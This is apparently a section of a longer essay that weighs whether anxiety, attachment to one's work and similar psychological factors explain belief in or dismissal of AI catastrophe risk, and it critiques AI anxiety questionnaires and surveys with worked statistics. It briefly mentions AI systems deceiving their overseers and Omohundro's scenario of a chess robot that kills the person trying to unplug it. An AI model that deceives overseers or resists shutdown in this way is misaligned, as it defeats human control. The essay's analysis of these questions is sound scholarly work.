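### Whether fear of AI catastrophe meets the conditions

Some of the causes critics propose look insensitive to the truth. Film-makers would have shown robots turning on their makers whether or not real AI was dangerous. Applause for alarming statements is also insensitive to the truth if audiences reward alarm without checking it. Anxiety is harder to classify. An anxious person might accept any frightening argument, good or bad, but might also check the evidence, like the worried residents below the dam who read the inspection report. For anxiety to meet the condition, anxious people would have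 to be about as likely to fear AI even if it were safe.

It is harder still to show that such a cause sustains the belief. Someone might see a film about killer robots at twelve, study machine learning at twenty and conclude at thirty that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence. The film helps to explain why they took up the subject, but whether it explains their present belief depends on what would change their mind. If they gave up the belief on learning that one of its premises was false, the premises were supporting it. Rationalisation would be the better explanation if they found a new argument each time an old one failed and their confidence never moved. A critic could document this by following particular people's statements over the years. The LessWrong essay on paranoia mostly offers a resemblance between the fear and a symptom, which cannot show that anyone is rationalising.

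Psychological framing is weakest on the remaining condition, because the reasons for concern are public. Even if everyone who now fears AI catastrophe did so only out of anxiety, a calm stranger could still check what can be checked in the four premises and decide whether they are convincing. Hamiel and Marcus evidently see this, since both spend much of their time on the premises. Kahane would add that someone can hold a justifiable belief without being justified in holding it. That is a fair criticism of an anxious believer who has never examined the premises, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to ignore them.

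Psychology may matter more when a belief rests on intuition. Kahane observes that in ethics reasons eventually run out and people fall back on intuition, so a debunking explanation of the intuition can leave a belief unsupported. Similarly, two people estimating p(doom) can read the same papers, give the four premises different probabilities and be unable to say much about why. Temperament could explain why their estimates differ. That explanation would count against both exact numbers, but much less against the view that the premises deserve investigation.

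If someone concludes that their high estimate of the risk came from anxiety, the natural replacement is whatever figure the remaining evidence supports, and there is no reason to assume that this figure is zero.

### How much one person's agreement is worth

Instead of relying on the argument for catastrophe itself, people often reason that well-informed people are worried, so there is probably something to worry about. Samuel Marks's remark that concern at Anthropic rises with seniority invites this inference, which is a reasonable one. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, describes arguments that a belief is probably true because its truth best explains why people hold it. He points out that a rival explanation of the belief can refute such an argument, even if offering one looks much like a textbook genetic fallacy. If the senior staff are worried because of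 temperament or social pressure, their worry is weaker evidence about AI. Psychological explanations are therefore relevant to the argument from who is worried, but not to the four premises.

Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, examines when it is reasonable to discount someone's opinion in this way. In an example he borrows from the philosopher David Christensen, you hear two young musicians, Kirsten and Aksel, and think Kirsten played much better. The man beside you prefers Aksel, but you then learn that he is Aksel's father. You can reasonably give his opinion less weight. But suppose he is also a professional contest judge whose training helps him avoid favouritism. Ballantyne calls something that offsets a bias in this way an enlightening factor, and argues that a critic should look for such factors as carefully as for the bias itself. An anxious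 AI researcher might have one too, such as technical training or a habit of asking sceptical colleagues to check their reasoning.

Ballantyne also warns against assuming that you are right and concluding that a clever, well-informed opponent must therefore be biased. Anyone could use this argument to dismiss anybody. It is also unsafe to trust the feeling of being unbiased. He compares this to flying a small aircraft at high altitude, where lack of oxygen can ruin a pilot's judgment while her reasoning still seems good to her. She can't detect the problem by introspection, so she needs an oxygen detector.

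An example with invented numbers shows how much a trait such as anxiety could matter. Suppose a listener has not examined an argument and gives it a 10% chance of being sound, meaning that its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them. A sound argument persuades anxious people 60% of the time, and an unsound one persuades them 50% of the time. For calm people, the figures are 40% and 10%. The listener then learns that the argument persuaded one particular person.

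It helps to imagine 1,000 such arguments, of which 100 are sound and 900 are not. An anxious person accepts 60 of the sound ones and 450 of the others. Only 60 of the 510 arguments that persuade this person are sound, or about 12%. A calm person accepts 40 of the sound arguments and 90 of the unsound ones, so 40 out of 130 are sound, or about 31%. The same calculation as a formula, known as Bayes' rule, is:

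P(sound | persuaded) = (0.1 × a) / (0.1 × a + 0.9 × b)

Here a is the chance that the person accepts a sound argument and b is the chance that they accept an unsound one. The listener can do a similar calculation for a person who hears the argument and rejects it.

| Person | Accepts a sound argument | Accepts an unsound argument | Chance it is sound if they accept it | Chance it is sound if they reject it |
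|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious | 60% | 50% | 12% | 8% |
| Calm | 40% | 10% | 31% | 7% |

The anxious person's agreement is weak evidence, but it still slightly raises the probability that the argument is sound. It would count against the argument only if anxious people accepted unsound arguments more often than sound ones. A critic therefore goes too far if they lower their estimate of the danger from AI because an anxious person fears it. The calm person's rejection is also weak evidence. In this example, calm people reject 60 of the 100 sound arguments, so their lack of concern lowers the probability only from 10% to 7%.

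How much a person's agreement counts as evidence depends on the ratio of a to b, not on how easily the person is persuaded. If anxious people accepted 60% of sound arguments and 15% of unsound ones, they would be persuaded more often than calm people, but their agreement would raise the probability to the same 31%. A survey that finds more worry about AI among anxious people cannot show whether they are poorer guides than calm people, because it records only how often people accept one argument whose soundness is in dispute. To estimate the ratio, researchers would have to test both groups on many arguments about danger for which the right answer is already known.

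Many people can make up for weak individual evidence if they judge independently. About eight anxious people, each persuaded separately, would persuade the listener as much as one calm person. If seven of them adopted the eighth's opinion, they would add no evidence, even if they were sincere. The claim that AI researchers influence one another, if true, could therefore matter more to a listener than the claim that they are anxious.

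All of this matters less once the listener can check the argument. Suppose the listener's check would approve 99% of sound arguments and only 1% of unsound ones. If the argument passes, its chance of being sound rises from 10% to about 92% before the listener considers anyone else's opinion. Learning that an anxious person was also persuaded raises it to 93%, while learning that a calm person was persuaded raises it to 98%, assuming that their mistakes are unrelated to the listener's. The difference between learning about the anxious person and learning about the calm one has shrunk from 19 percentage points to 5. If the argument fails the check, its chance of being sound stays below half a percent whichever of them was persuaded. Lewis made this point with the bank balance. His friend could do the sum, and after that had little use for a theory of Lewis's character.

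Nobody can fully check the case for AI catastrophe. Outsiders can study published experiments on whether AI systems deceive their overseers, and can look for evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. But they cannot see what a company keeps private, and nobody can run an experiment on a superintelligence that does not exist. Many people also lack the time or training to follow the public evidence. Outsiders' judgments therefore rest partly on other people's word, and it is reasonable to ask what might have influenced those people, including the ones who say there is nothing to fear. Credentials may help with this, though they raise difficulties of their own.

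If Lewis's friend could not see the accounts, he would have to rely on what he knew of Lewis. Knowing how often Lewis's earlier sums had agreed with the bank's would help him more than knowing that Lewis was a hopeful man.

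## The view that psychology explains dismissal as well as fear

People who dismiss a danger also have temperaments, careers and friends. If these can lead someone to fear a catastrophe that isn't coming, they can presumably also lead someone to overlook a real one. Many who argue this are worried about AI themselves. Some only want to return an insult, while others apply the argument to their own side too.

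Sceptics of AI risk offer psychological explanations for their opponents' views, and their opponents do the same. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks arguments about AI risk into chains of premises and counts the speakers who used each one. Six speakers said that researchers and institutions respond with denial, self-censorship or motivated cognition (reasoning bent towards the answer a person wants) because the risks are unsettling. Two attributed the public's fear to fiction and culture, and one attributed talk of existential risk to men's anxiety about their status. These numbers are too small to show which side offers such explanations more often.

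### Attachment to one's own work

In May 2023 a BBC headline said that Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, felt "lost" over his life's work. Bengio explained in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023) that he had never said so, and had been trying to describe how hard it was to change his mind about whether that work was good for humanity.

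Bengio began his research in 1986 and for most of his career saw it as pure science. AI was so far from matching people that he gave little thought to misuse or loss of control. He then read a draft of *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2019 book about the danger of losing control of superhuman AI. He understood the argument but continued to feel good about his work, "somehow looking the other way". He believed human-level AI was decades to centuries away and that society would benefit greatly from AI long before then.

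When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, its command of language impressed him more than its mistakes did. GPT-4 later reasoned better, although he thought its design had probably not changed. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He also read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

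Bengio thinks researchers resist the conclusion that their work could be destructive because they want to believe that they are good and that their work is useful. A researcher who suspects otherwise will be tempted to brush the thought aside or look for a reassuring argument. Bengio told TIME in August 2023 that reaching that conclusion was like learning "you've been actually building a bomb that's going to kill everyone".

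Bengio's story also has a simpler explanation. Someone who expects human-level AI in a century has a sensible reason to leave its dangers to others, and Bengio became worried when new evidence changed his estimate of when it would arrive. Attachment to his work may have added little. The evidence for it is mostly his own memory of avoiding the subject, and people who have changed their minds may judge their former selves harshly. His search for ChatGPT's failures may have been a defence against bad news, but careful scientists also look for flaws in surprising results.

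Bengio uses the same psychology to explain why leading AI researchers, whom he considers rational and well-meaning, disagree so strongly about the risk. He points to self-serving bias and to confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already thinks, and says he probably has biases of his own. He wants researchers to give weight to every view consistent with facts and logic, so he criticises both people who are certain of doom and people who ridicule the danger as science fiction.

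Two of his own examples, however, show how people could disagree without any bias. In the first, several machine-learning models fit the same data equally well but make very different predictions outside the range of that data. Two researchers could likewise agree on the existing evidence but disagree about superintelligence. In the second, from 1939, Enrico Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at 10%. Fermi thought the conservative course was to play that possibility down, while his colleague Leo Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. Two people with the same p(doom) could also disagree about what caution requires.

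If attachment to AI work strongly influenced people's views, experts should worry less than the public. PsyPost's *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* describes a survey in which the public feared a total loss of human control, while academic specialists rated such outcomes highly unlikely. But specialists would also worry less if they knew more about AI and the danger were small. Samuel Marks's remark that concern at Anthropic rises with seniority fits the theory poorly, since senior staff have usually invested the most in the work.

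Attachment can also make people resist reassuring evidence. Someone who has spent ten years trying to prevent an AI catastrophe might find it painful to learn that there was never any danger. Bengio told TIME that he intended to move his own research towards AI safety, so by his theory he too would have a reason to resist such evidence.

### Motives for dismissing the risk and for embracing it

Joep Meindertsma, the founder of PauseAI, and Igor Ivanov, a psychotherapist with clients who work on AI safety, discussed these motives in a conversation they published in 2023. Both call themselves "doomers". They admit that they notice the other camp's faults more easily than their own, and that two sceptics discussing doomers' delusions would probably find plenty.

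Meindertsma says people often tell him they would rather not think about AI risk because it sounds so bad. Ivanov's mother told him she wanted to believe he was wrong. Meindertsma explains such reactions with cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting ideas. His listeners can accept that he will eat cornflakes tomorrow without changing any other belief. If they accept that AI may kill them, they have to reconsider their plans and feel that they should act, but most have no idea how, so it is easier to reject the claim. He expects people to accept the danger more readily if they can see something to do about it. An experimenter could test this by giving two groups the same argument and telling only one of them about a practical way to help.

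Ivanov compares the present with the period before the invasion of Ukraine, when he was living in Russia. Troops were gathering at the border, but his friends called it sabre-rattling, and only people they considered crazy predicted a war. A few days before the invasion, he realised that war was possible, but he was still shocked when it began. The story shows that sensible people can miss a visible danger. Like the sceptics' lists of failed prophecies, though, it is a selected example, because Ivanov chose a warning that came true.

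The two are equally frank about why people might believe in the risk. Ivanov says he is somewhat anxious by nature. He also enjoys the work, likes being among clever people, sees career opportunities and is flattered to belong to a group working on what may be the world's most important problem. When poor health kept him from working for a few months, he thought much less about AI risk. Meindertsma mostly feels responsible, but he also owns a software company that AI may make useless, and wonders whether that affects him.

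The fear of seeming crazy discourages some people from expressing alarm. Meindertsma says that more people than ever think him a lunatic. Ivanov believes that superhuman AI might arrive in two years, but feels a strong incentive to say ten so that strangers won't think he's crazy. If many people do this, public statements understate how worried they are. Kuran and Sunstein's theory of cascades also allows for people who act more worried than they are to please those around them. The same person could do both, exaggerating to worried colleagues and playing down the fear to everyone else. Anonymous surveys would help to show which is more common.

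The conversation is weakest on the sceptics' arguments. Meindertsma observes that sceptics give very diverse reasons: dangerous AI is far off, it will be safe by default, or developers will not build it unless they can make it safe. He also repeats another campaigner's description of such arguments as "layers of cope". But the case for catastrophe has four premises, and people who doubt different premises will give different reasons. The claim that sceptics are coping is also hard to refute if every objection counts as evidence for it. A sceptic who treats each new argument for the danger as further proof of anxiety makes the same mistake.

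### Measuring pessimism aversion

Psychologists have tried to measure the tendency to avoid thinking about alarming possibilities, using an idea from Suleyman and Bhaskar's *The Coming Wave* (2023). Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, describes getting blank stares when he warned a boardroom of technology leaders that AI could destroy jobs, invade privacy and provide new cyberweapons. Years later, at a university seminar he attended, a professor warned that one person could probably make a pathogen capable of killing a billion people. The audience squirmed and looked for reasons the professor might be wrong, and that evening everyone, including Suleyman by his own account, chatted over dinner as usual.

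He calls this reaction pessimism aversion, the tendency to ignore, downplay or reject accounts of the future that seem too negative. He considers it especially common among elites. It is hard to tell from his scenes how much of the reaction was aversion, because some people in the boardroom gave reasons. They asked why economic indicators showed no sign of the job losses he predicted, and argued that AI would create new demand and therefore new jobs.

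Ivanov suspected a coping mechanism even in Suleyman, who calls the containment of AI impossible and yet says that it must be possible. Ivanov also admitted that he could see the logic of this position. Suleyman may simply mean that containment looks infeasible, but that the consequences of failure are bad enough that people should keep trying.

*On pessimism aversion in the context of artificial intelligence* (2025) applies the idea to AI in a study of 543 people from several countries. It defines AI pessimism aversion as an overly optimistic view of AI's benefits that neglects its potential dangers. Scores overlapped strongly with participants' answers to single questions about how positive and how negative they felt about AI.

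The study also measured locus of control, a concept that *From Locus of Control to Fear* traces to the psychologist Julian Rotter's work in 1966. People with an internal locus of control believe that their own actions largely determine what happens to them, while people with an external one credit chance or other people. Those with a more internal locus had more positive attitudes to AI, and pessimism aversion partly mediated the link. This is consistent with a sense of control encouraging people to disregard the dangers of AI, which in turn makes them like it more.

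It is doubtful that the study measured a bias. A view of AI is overly optimistic only if AI is more dangerous than that view assumes, which is the matter in dispute. Someone may be optimistic about AI because they have never considered the dangers, or because they studied them and found the arguments weak. A measure of neglect would have to distinguish these two people, for example by asking them to state the best case for a danger they reject, or by recording whether they choose to read new evidence of it. Without such a check, "pessimism aversion" may be little more than a new name for optimism about AI. Counting belief in the danger as a symptom of anxiety would be the same mistake.

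The overlap also makes the mediation hard to interpret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pessimism aversion and positive attitude are the same opinion measured twice. Each measure is imperfect, so they correlate at 0.6, and locus of control correlates at 0.2 with both. With L for locus of control, X for pessimism aversion and Y for attitude, the part of the link between L and Y that does not pass through X is:

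direct part = (r_LY − r_XY × r_LX) / (1 − r_LX²) = (0.2 − 0.6 × 0.2) / (1 − 0.2²) ≈ 0.08

The calculation assigns the other 0.12, more than half of the link between locus of control and attitude, to pessimism aversion, even though nothing mediates that link in this example. A researcher would therefore find partial mediation if the new measure were only the old one under another name.

The researchers had expected people who dislike taking risks to show less pessimism aversion, but the two were more or less unrelated. This is slight evidence against the idea that AI optimists simply like taking risks. However, the study was about general attitudes to AI, and a person can be enthusiastic about AI in medicine and still fear a superintelligence. Believing that you control your own life is also different from believing that humanity could control a superintelligence.

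### How far the symmetry goes

A critic who discounts worried people just because anxiety can distort judgment should also discount sceptics, since comfort and careers can distort it too. To discount only one group, the critic needs evidence that its bias is stronger. Most people who use psychological framing lack that evidence, so the symmetry argument succeeds against them. But it does not show that worried people are unbiased, even if they are right that sceptics are in denial.

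The truth also need not lie halfway between the two sides. Suppose worried people put the risk at 50%, which is too high, and sceptics put it at 1%, which is too low. Expressed as odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not), these estimates are 1 and 1/99. The right answer depends on how much each group has distorted the odds.

| Worried people overstate the odds by a factor of | Sceptics understate the odds by a factor of | Estimate without the biases |
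|---|---|---|
| 50 | about 2 | 2% |
| about 10 | about 10 | 9% |
| 2 | about 50 | 33% |

All three rows are consistent with both sides being biased, but they would justify very different policies. The estimate could fall outside this range if one group's bias ran in an unexpected direction. For example, worried people might play down their fears to seem respectable.

Researchers could compare the two biases by testing how each group treats evidence it dislikes. They could write a report of an experiment on whether an AI system deceives its overseers, and include a serious flaw in the method. Half of each group would read that the system was safe, and half that it was dangerous. If worried readers spotted the flaw 70% of the time when the result was reassuring and 50% when it was alarming, their bias would be 20 percentage points. If sceptics spotted it 75% of the time when the result was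 alarming and 45% when it was reassuring, their bias would be 30 points, and they would be the more biased group on this task.

Researchers could also ask both groups to predict what AI will be able to do in a year and how often it will cause serious accidents, then check whether one group made larger errors, always in the same direction. A group that regularly overstated such dangers would deserve less trust about larger ones, although accurate forecasts about next year's models would not guarantee good judgment about a superintelligence.

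Researchers could test Bengio's theory about attachment by asking people for their p(doom) before and after they leave the field. Resignations are a poor test, because people such as Coxon resign when they are already worried. Layoffs and retirements would be fairer, since they usually have little to do with the person's view of the risk. If attachment matters, people who built AI systems should become more worried after they leave, and people who worked on AI safety should become less worried.

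## How anxiety about AI is measured, and where the scales go wrong

To test whether anxiety explains people's belief that AI is dangerous, researchers need to measure distress about AI separately from that belief. Psychologists have been writing questionnaires on AI anxiety since 2019, and researchers have given them to teachers, nurses, students and the general public. The best-known questionnaire mixes the two, so people can score as more anxious just because they think AI is dangerous.

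### From an alleged mistake to a questionnaire

As a research term, "AI anxiety" owes much to Johnson and Verdicchio's short 2017 article *AI Anxiety*. They used it for the fear, voiced by Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates, Elon Musk and others, that AI could get out of control. They argued that much of this fear comes from misunderstanding, which they traced to three mistakes.

One mistake is sociotechnical blindness, which means forgetting that a program does nothing without people and institutions. A trading program has no effect until somebody installs it in a stock exchange, where people trade shares in real companies to make money. Another mistake is confusion about autonomy. Engineers may call a robot vacuum cleaner autonomous because it steers itself around a flat, but other people take the word to mean free will. The last is imagining an end point, such as a superintelligence, while ignoring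 the many human decisions that would have to come first.

Johnson and Verdicchio apply this to a scenario by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in which a chess-playing robot kills the person who tries to unplug it. They ask who put the knife in the robot's hand. The question is fair, since somebody would have had to build the arm, the sensors and the software. But those people are already part of the argument for AI catastrophe, whose first two premises are about what developers will build and how poorly they will understand it. Johnson and Verdicchio also share a version of this worry. They write that people may be tempted to adopt AI systems that nobody has tested properly, and that "inadequately bounded AI can go out of human control". They conclude that anxiety is justified as long as it is directed at the people who make the decisions. Their article analyses other people's arguments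 and has no data on anxious people.

Two years later, Wang and Wang in Taiwan turned the idea into the AI Anxiety Scale. According to Terzi's *An adaptation of artificial intelligence anxiety scale into Turkish* (2020), they gathered 59 statements, dropped nine on the advice of experts, gave the remaining 50 to 301 people and kept 21. Respondents rate each statement from 1 to 7, so totals run from 21 to 147.

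| Part of the scale | Statements | What they are about |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | 8 | Learning to use AI, or failing to keep up with it |
| Job replacement | 6 | AI taking jobs, replacing humans, or making people lazy and dependent |
| Sociotechnical blindness | 4 | Misuse, unspecified problems, loss of control, robot autonomy |
| AI configuration | 3 | Finding humanoid robots scary or intimidating |

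Li and Huang's *Dimensions of artificial intelligence anxiety* (2020) includes existential risk among eight kinds of anxiety about AI. The other seven concern privacy, biased behaviour, job loss, learning, ethical violations, artificial consciousness and lack of transparency. The paper also proposes four ways people acquire such fears: they have a bad experience with AI, see or hear of others being harmed, learn about the risks from the media, or feel uneasy without any relevant experience to recall. Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, so fear of one cannot come from direct experience. A single total across all eight kinds would reveal little about that fear, because a translator who expects to lose her job and a researcher who expects human extinction could get the same score.

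### Belief counted as fear

Item overlap occurs when a scale meant to measure an emotion includes questions about the belief that the emotion is supposed to explain. In the AI Anxiety Scale, it is clearest in the four statements on "sociotechnical blindness". In two of them, respondents rate how afraid they are that an AI product "may get out of control and malfunction" and that AI "may lead to robot autonomy". Agreeing with either statement can raise the anxiety score by up to six points. Yet anyone who has studied the subject and concluded that AI could escape control, probably including Johnson and Verdicchio, would find it hard to disagree.

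The wording is a partial defence, because "I am afraid that" is about fear, and a person who expects developers to lose control but feels calm about it could answer 1. In English, though, people also use the phrase to introduce an unwelcome opinion, as in "I'm afraid it's going to rain". The German translation uses "Ich habe Angst", which is harder to read that way. Even in German, nobody fears robot autonomy if they think it's impossible, so the score still depends on belief as well as feeling.

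Someone who enjoys learning about AI and has no objection to humanoid robots might give the lowest rating, 1, to all 11 statements on those subjects. If she also thinks AI will do great harm to society, she might give the highest rating, 7, to the other ten. Her total would be 81 (11 × 1 + 10 × 7). *Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German* (Hajek, Zwar and colleagues, 2025) found an average of 69.6 among 3,270 adults in Germany. She would therefore count as more anxious than average, although nothing in her answers shows that she loses sleep over AI. Hajek and colleagues also point out that there is no agreed score above which AI anxiety becomes a problem.

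The label "sociotechnical blindness" is also misleading, because none of the four statements under it tests whether a respondent has made the mistake that Johnson and Verdicchio described. Among the 222 Turkish teachers in Terzi's study, the fear that people may misuse AI had the highest average of all 21 statements, at 4.83 out of 7, and a teacher who worries about misuse has not forgotten that people are involved.

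Later researchers have interpreted the label in different ways. *Psychological Contracts and Emotional Labor in the Age of AI* uses it to mean misconceptions about AI's autonomy, including the belief that AI may operate without human oversight. *Digital Self‐Efficacy, AI Anxiety, Academic Burnout* describes it as an inability to understand AI's inner workings. *Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Levels Among Healthcare Professionals*, which pools results from several studies, connects it with a lack of knowledge. The four statements under the label measure only how much people worry, but readers of these papers could easily conclude that frightened people are ignorant.

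Some researchers try to separate anxiety about AI from rational concern. *Born to Fear the Machine?*, a study of genetic and environmental influences on attitudes to AI, used a questionnaire that classes "Robots scare me" as personal unease and "Robots may make us even lazier" as a rational worry about society. The AI Anxiety Scale counts an almost identical statement about laziness as anxiety.

Item overlap can also produce correlations that tell researchers nothing about psychology. Suppose that distress about AI and belief in the danger vary by the same amount from person to person and are completely unrelated. If a scale takes a share w of its score from belief and the rest from distress, its correlation with belief will be:

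r = w / √(w² + (1 − w)²)

When belief in the danger has a weight (w) of 0.2 in the anxiety score, roughly the share of four statements in 21, the correlation between the score and belief is 0.24. When w is 0.5, the correlation is 0.71. A researcher would report that anxious people are more likely to believe in the danger, though in this example they are not.

A survey of 1,151 adults may have a similar problem. In *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, Uğur and Dursun reported that sociotechnical blindness was one of the strongest predictors of general AI anxiety. They had adapted both measures from the AI Anxiety Scale. Their statistical checks indicated that the two were distinct, but a person who worries about AI's effects on society is likely to score high on both, so the link is weak evidence about what causes the anxiety. The other strong predictor was "technoparanoia", their name for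 anxiety about surveillance, control and the misuse of AI. The name implies that the worry is irrational, which the survey did not test.

Defenders of the scale can point to its excellent reliability. In Germany its internal consistency, a measure of how closely answers to the different statements go together, was 0.97 out of a possible 1. *Reliability generalization of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale* (Yıldırım, Gündüz and Şahin, 2026) is devoted to this property. But a scale can give consistent results and still be inaccurate if it makes the same error every time.

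### Deciding when a fear is out of proportion

Some people do suffer over AI, whatever the faults of the scales, and clinicians have to decide how to help them. *Artificial intelligence anxiety* (Jo, 2026) reviews the research for psychiatrists. Jo writes that AI anxiety is not an established diagnosis and is better understood as a response to stress that can set off or worsen other problems. Evidence that it causes psychiatric symptoms is limited. Jo cites a survey of 217 Romanian adults in which those who felt more stress from AI-related technology also had more symptoms of anxiety, but the researchers questioned people only once and used a general measure of stress from technology.

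Jo's review includes fear of catastrophe among five kinds of AI anxiety. For each kind, Jo wants clinicians to distinguish valid concern from fear that is persistently excessive and disproportionate to the actual threat. Jo also lists "overestimation of probability" among the habits of thought that cognitive behavioural therapy can address. Patients in this therapy learn to examine the thoughts behind their distress and consider alternatives.

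But a clinician needs an estimate of the threat to call a fear disproportionate. A therapist who treats fear of flying can look up how often airliners crash, but there is no such record for superintelligence. Suppose a patient puts the chance that AI will kill everyone at 10%. That is far too high if the right figure is 0.1%, and too low if it is 20%. Psychiatric training does not help anyone choose between those figures, so clinicians who called the patient's estimate a symptom would be relying on their own estimates of the risk. The patient could also reply that Anthropic's Evan Hubinger gives a figure above 10%. Jo notes that warnings from prominent experts may strengthen such fears, but an expert's warning can also be a reason for concern.

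In Jo's example of therapy, a patient who thinks "AI will completely replace my job" learns to think instead that AI may automate some tasks while human judgment and relationships remain crucial. The new thought is also a forecast, and it may be too optimistic for some jobs.

Clinicians can do much of their work without estimating the risk from AI. They can find out whether a patient is sleeping, working and seeing friends, and whether the patient searches for AI news compulsively. Someone who reads about AI until four every morning has a problem whether the risk is 0.1% or 20%, since the reading does nothing to reduce the risk. A therapist can help them cut back without trying to change their estimate. Jo also recommends acceptance and commitment therapy, in which people learn to act on what matters to them while the uncertainty remains. That seems better suited to fear of catastrophe than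 arguing about probabilities.

### The survey in which 96% feared death

Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues (2024) surveyed 300 people in Saudi Arabia for *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)* and reported that 96% of them feared death in the context of rapid advances in AI. None of the existential anxiety questions was about being killed by machines, so the figure does not show that nearly everyone surveyed feared that.

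Some of the confusion comes from two meanings of "existential". An existential catastrophe threatens humanity's survival or its future, while existential anxiety, in Paul Tillich's theory, is a person's unease about death, fate, emptiness, meaninglessness, guilt and condemnation. Alkhalifah and colleagues used Tillich's theory. They added the words "In terms of recent Artificial intelligence development" to the start of each statement in an existing 13-item yes-or-no questionnaire on these six concerns. Participants then judged statements such as "I often think about death, and this causes me anxiety", which many people could truthfully agree with even if AI did not exist. Alkhalifah and colleagues gave nobody the questionnaire without the added phrase, so they could not tell how much of the anxiety was related to AI.

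Some of the fear of death recorded in the study was probably not about AI. Of the 300 participants, 143 said they were not aware of recent developments in AI such as ChatGPT. By the study's count, only 12 participants had no fear of death, so at least 131 of those 143 must have been counted as fearing death "in terms of" developments they had just said they were unaware of.

The counting method also raised the percentages. Each concern had two statements, except fate, which had three. Alkhalifah and colleagues do not explain how many anxious answers counted as having a concern, but judging by their tables, one was enough. The share they report for every concern is higher than the share who gave the anxious answer to any single statement about it, and a stricter rule could not produce that result.

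Under this rule, a person who tossed a coin for every answer would have a 75% chance of showing any concern with two statements (1 − 0.5²) and an 87.5% chance with three (1 − 0.5³). Alkhalifah and colleagues reported emptiness in 79% of participants and fate in 86.3%. The coin-toss comparison is a calculation from their published tables, as is everything in the last column below, and neither appears in their article. (The fair comparison for fate may be 75%. The average scores of the age groups imply 250 fewer anxious answers than the table of statements does. One of the statements about fate received exactly 250 anxious answers, so they may have left it out of the scoring.)

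| Concern | Anxious answer to the direct statement | Anxious answer to the reversed statement | Reported as having the concern | Anxious answer to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 90.3% | 61.7% | 96% | 56% |
| Condemnation | 87.3% | 76.7% | 93% | 71% |
| Meaninglessness | 80% | 82.3% | 92.7% | 70% |
| Guilt | 78.3% | 69.7% | 87.7% | 60% |
| Emptiness | 52.3% | 57% | 79% | 30% |

If Alkhalifah and colleagues counted anyone who gave an anxious answer to either statement, requiring an anxious answer to both would have lowered the figure for fear of death from 96% to 56%, and for emptiness from 79% to 30%. Answering by coin toss would give 25% under the stricter rule, so the answers as a whole were not random. But some are hard to make sense of. At least 86 of the 300 people must have agreed both that death makes them anxious and that they are "not anxious about death", since 271 agreed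 with the first statement and 115 with the second. On the same assumption about counting, the correlation between the two answers about death was about 0.02, and it was equally low for emptiness. Statements meant to detect the same feeling should correlate much more strongly.

The reverse-scored statements cause part of the problem. Anyone who answers no to "I never think about emptiness" gets a point for anxiety, although the answer shows only that they have thought about it. Another statement is that the person is not anxious about death because they are prepared for whatever it may bring. Someone who is neither anxious nor prepared can't answer this accurately, because it combines a feeling with an explanation.

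The participants were also an unusual group. Alkhalifah and colleagues used a convenience sample, distributing the questionnaire in English through social media and accepting anyone willing to answer. Half the participants were aged 20 to 30. The survey ended for anyone who reported a history of mental illness, because the researchers did not want existing conditions to affect the scores. That precaution is sensible in a study of how AI affects healthy people, but it excluded many of the people most likely to be anxious, so the survey cannot show whether anxious people fear AI more than others.

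### What a sound test would need

A better study would measure belief and distress separately. Researchers could measure belief by asking participants for the probability that AI will cause human extinction by a particular year. They could measure distress by asking how often in the past two weeks thoughts about AI had kept participants awake or stopped them from working. Researchers could then distinguish an engineer who calmly answers 20% from a student who answers 1% and cannot sleep.

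The study would also need a measure of general anxiety that never mentions AI, preferably placed before the questions about AI so that those questions do not affect the answers. Hajek and colleagues used a standard seven-question measure, though they placed it after the AI Anxiety Scale. Scores on the two correlated at 0.34, but because of the item overlap, we cannot tell from this figure whether anxious people are more likely to believe in the danger or are only more upset by it.

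Researchers should ask the same questions about at least one other threat, such as nuclear war. Suppose anxious people put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 12% and calm people at 6%. If anxious people also gave nuclear war twice the probability, they would seem to rate dangers higher in general. If the two groups agreed about nuclear war, the explanation would have to involve something particular to AI. The Saudi study needed a simpler comparison, in which half the participants, chosen at random, answered the original 13 statements with no mention of AI. If 94% of that half had shown a fear of death, the phrase about AI would have accounted for about two percentage points.

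Researchers would also have to question the same people several times to see whether general anxiety tends to rise before or after p(doom). A panel surveyed in August 2026 and again in October could have shown whether Coxon's resignation post alarmed mainly people who were already anxious.

The sample should also represent the population. Hajek and colleagues matched theirs to German adults by age, sex and region, which most studies of AI anxiety have not done. But they sent 28,886 invitations and received only 3,272 completed questionnaires, and they suspect that people who fear technology are less likely to join online panels. A random sample that included people who rarely go online would reduce this problem, but it would contain few people who are convinced that a catastrophe is coming. If 3% of adults put the chance of catastrophe above 50%, a survey of 1,000 would include about 30 of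 them, too few for a reliable comparison. Researchers would have to recruit more of them separately, along with people who know as much about AI but are not convinced.

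## Whether worry about AI catastrophe goes with anxiety and personality

People who score high on neuroticism tend to view AI slightly more negatively, though some surveys have found no link. Nearly all of these surveys asked about AI in general, and whether someone likes or uses chatbots doesn't reliably show whether they fear human extinction. Only a few surveys have asked about anything close to an AI takeover, and their results are harder to interpret.

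### General attitudes to AI

In *Attitudes towards AI* (2024), Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues predicted that neurotic people would dislike AI, and registered the prediction before collecting data. They recruited 353 American adults through an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept 298 after removing those who answered carelessly or too fast. Participants rated twelve statements about AI, half favourable and half unfavourable, and completed a 44-question test of the Big Five personality traits.

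Contrary to the prediction, neuroticism was not clearly related to favourable attitudes towards AI. The correlation was -0.07, too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of that size. When Stein and colleagues compared people who were alike in age, gender and the other traits, the estimate became positive (0.10) but was still indistinguishable from chance. The sign probably changed because the more neurotic participants were also much less agreeable (r = -0.53), and disagreeable people liked AI less.

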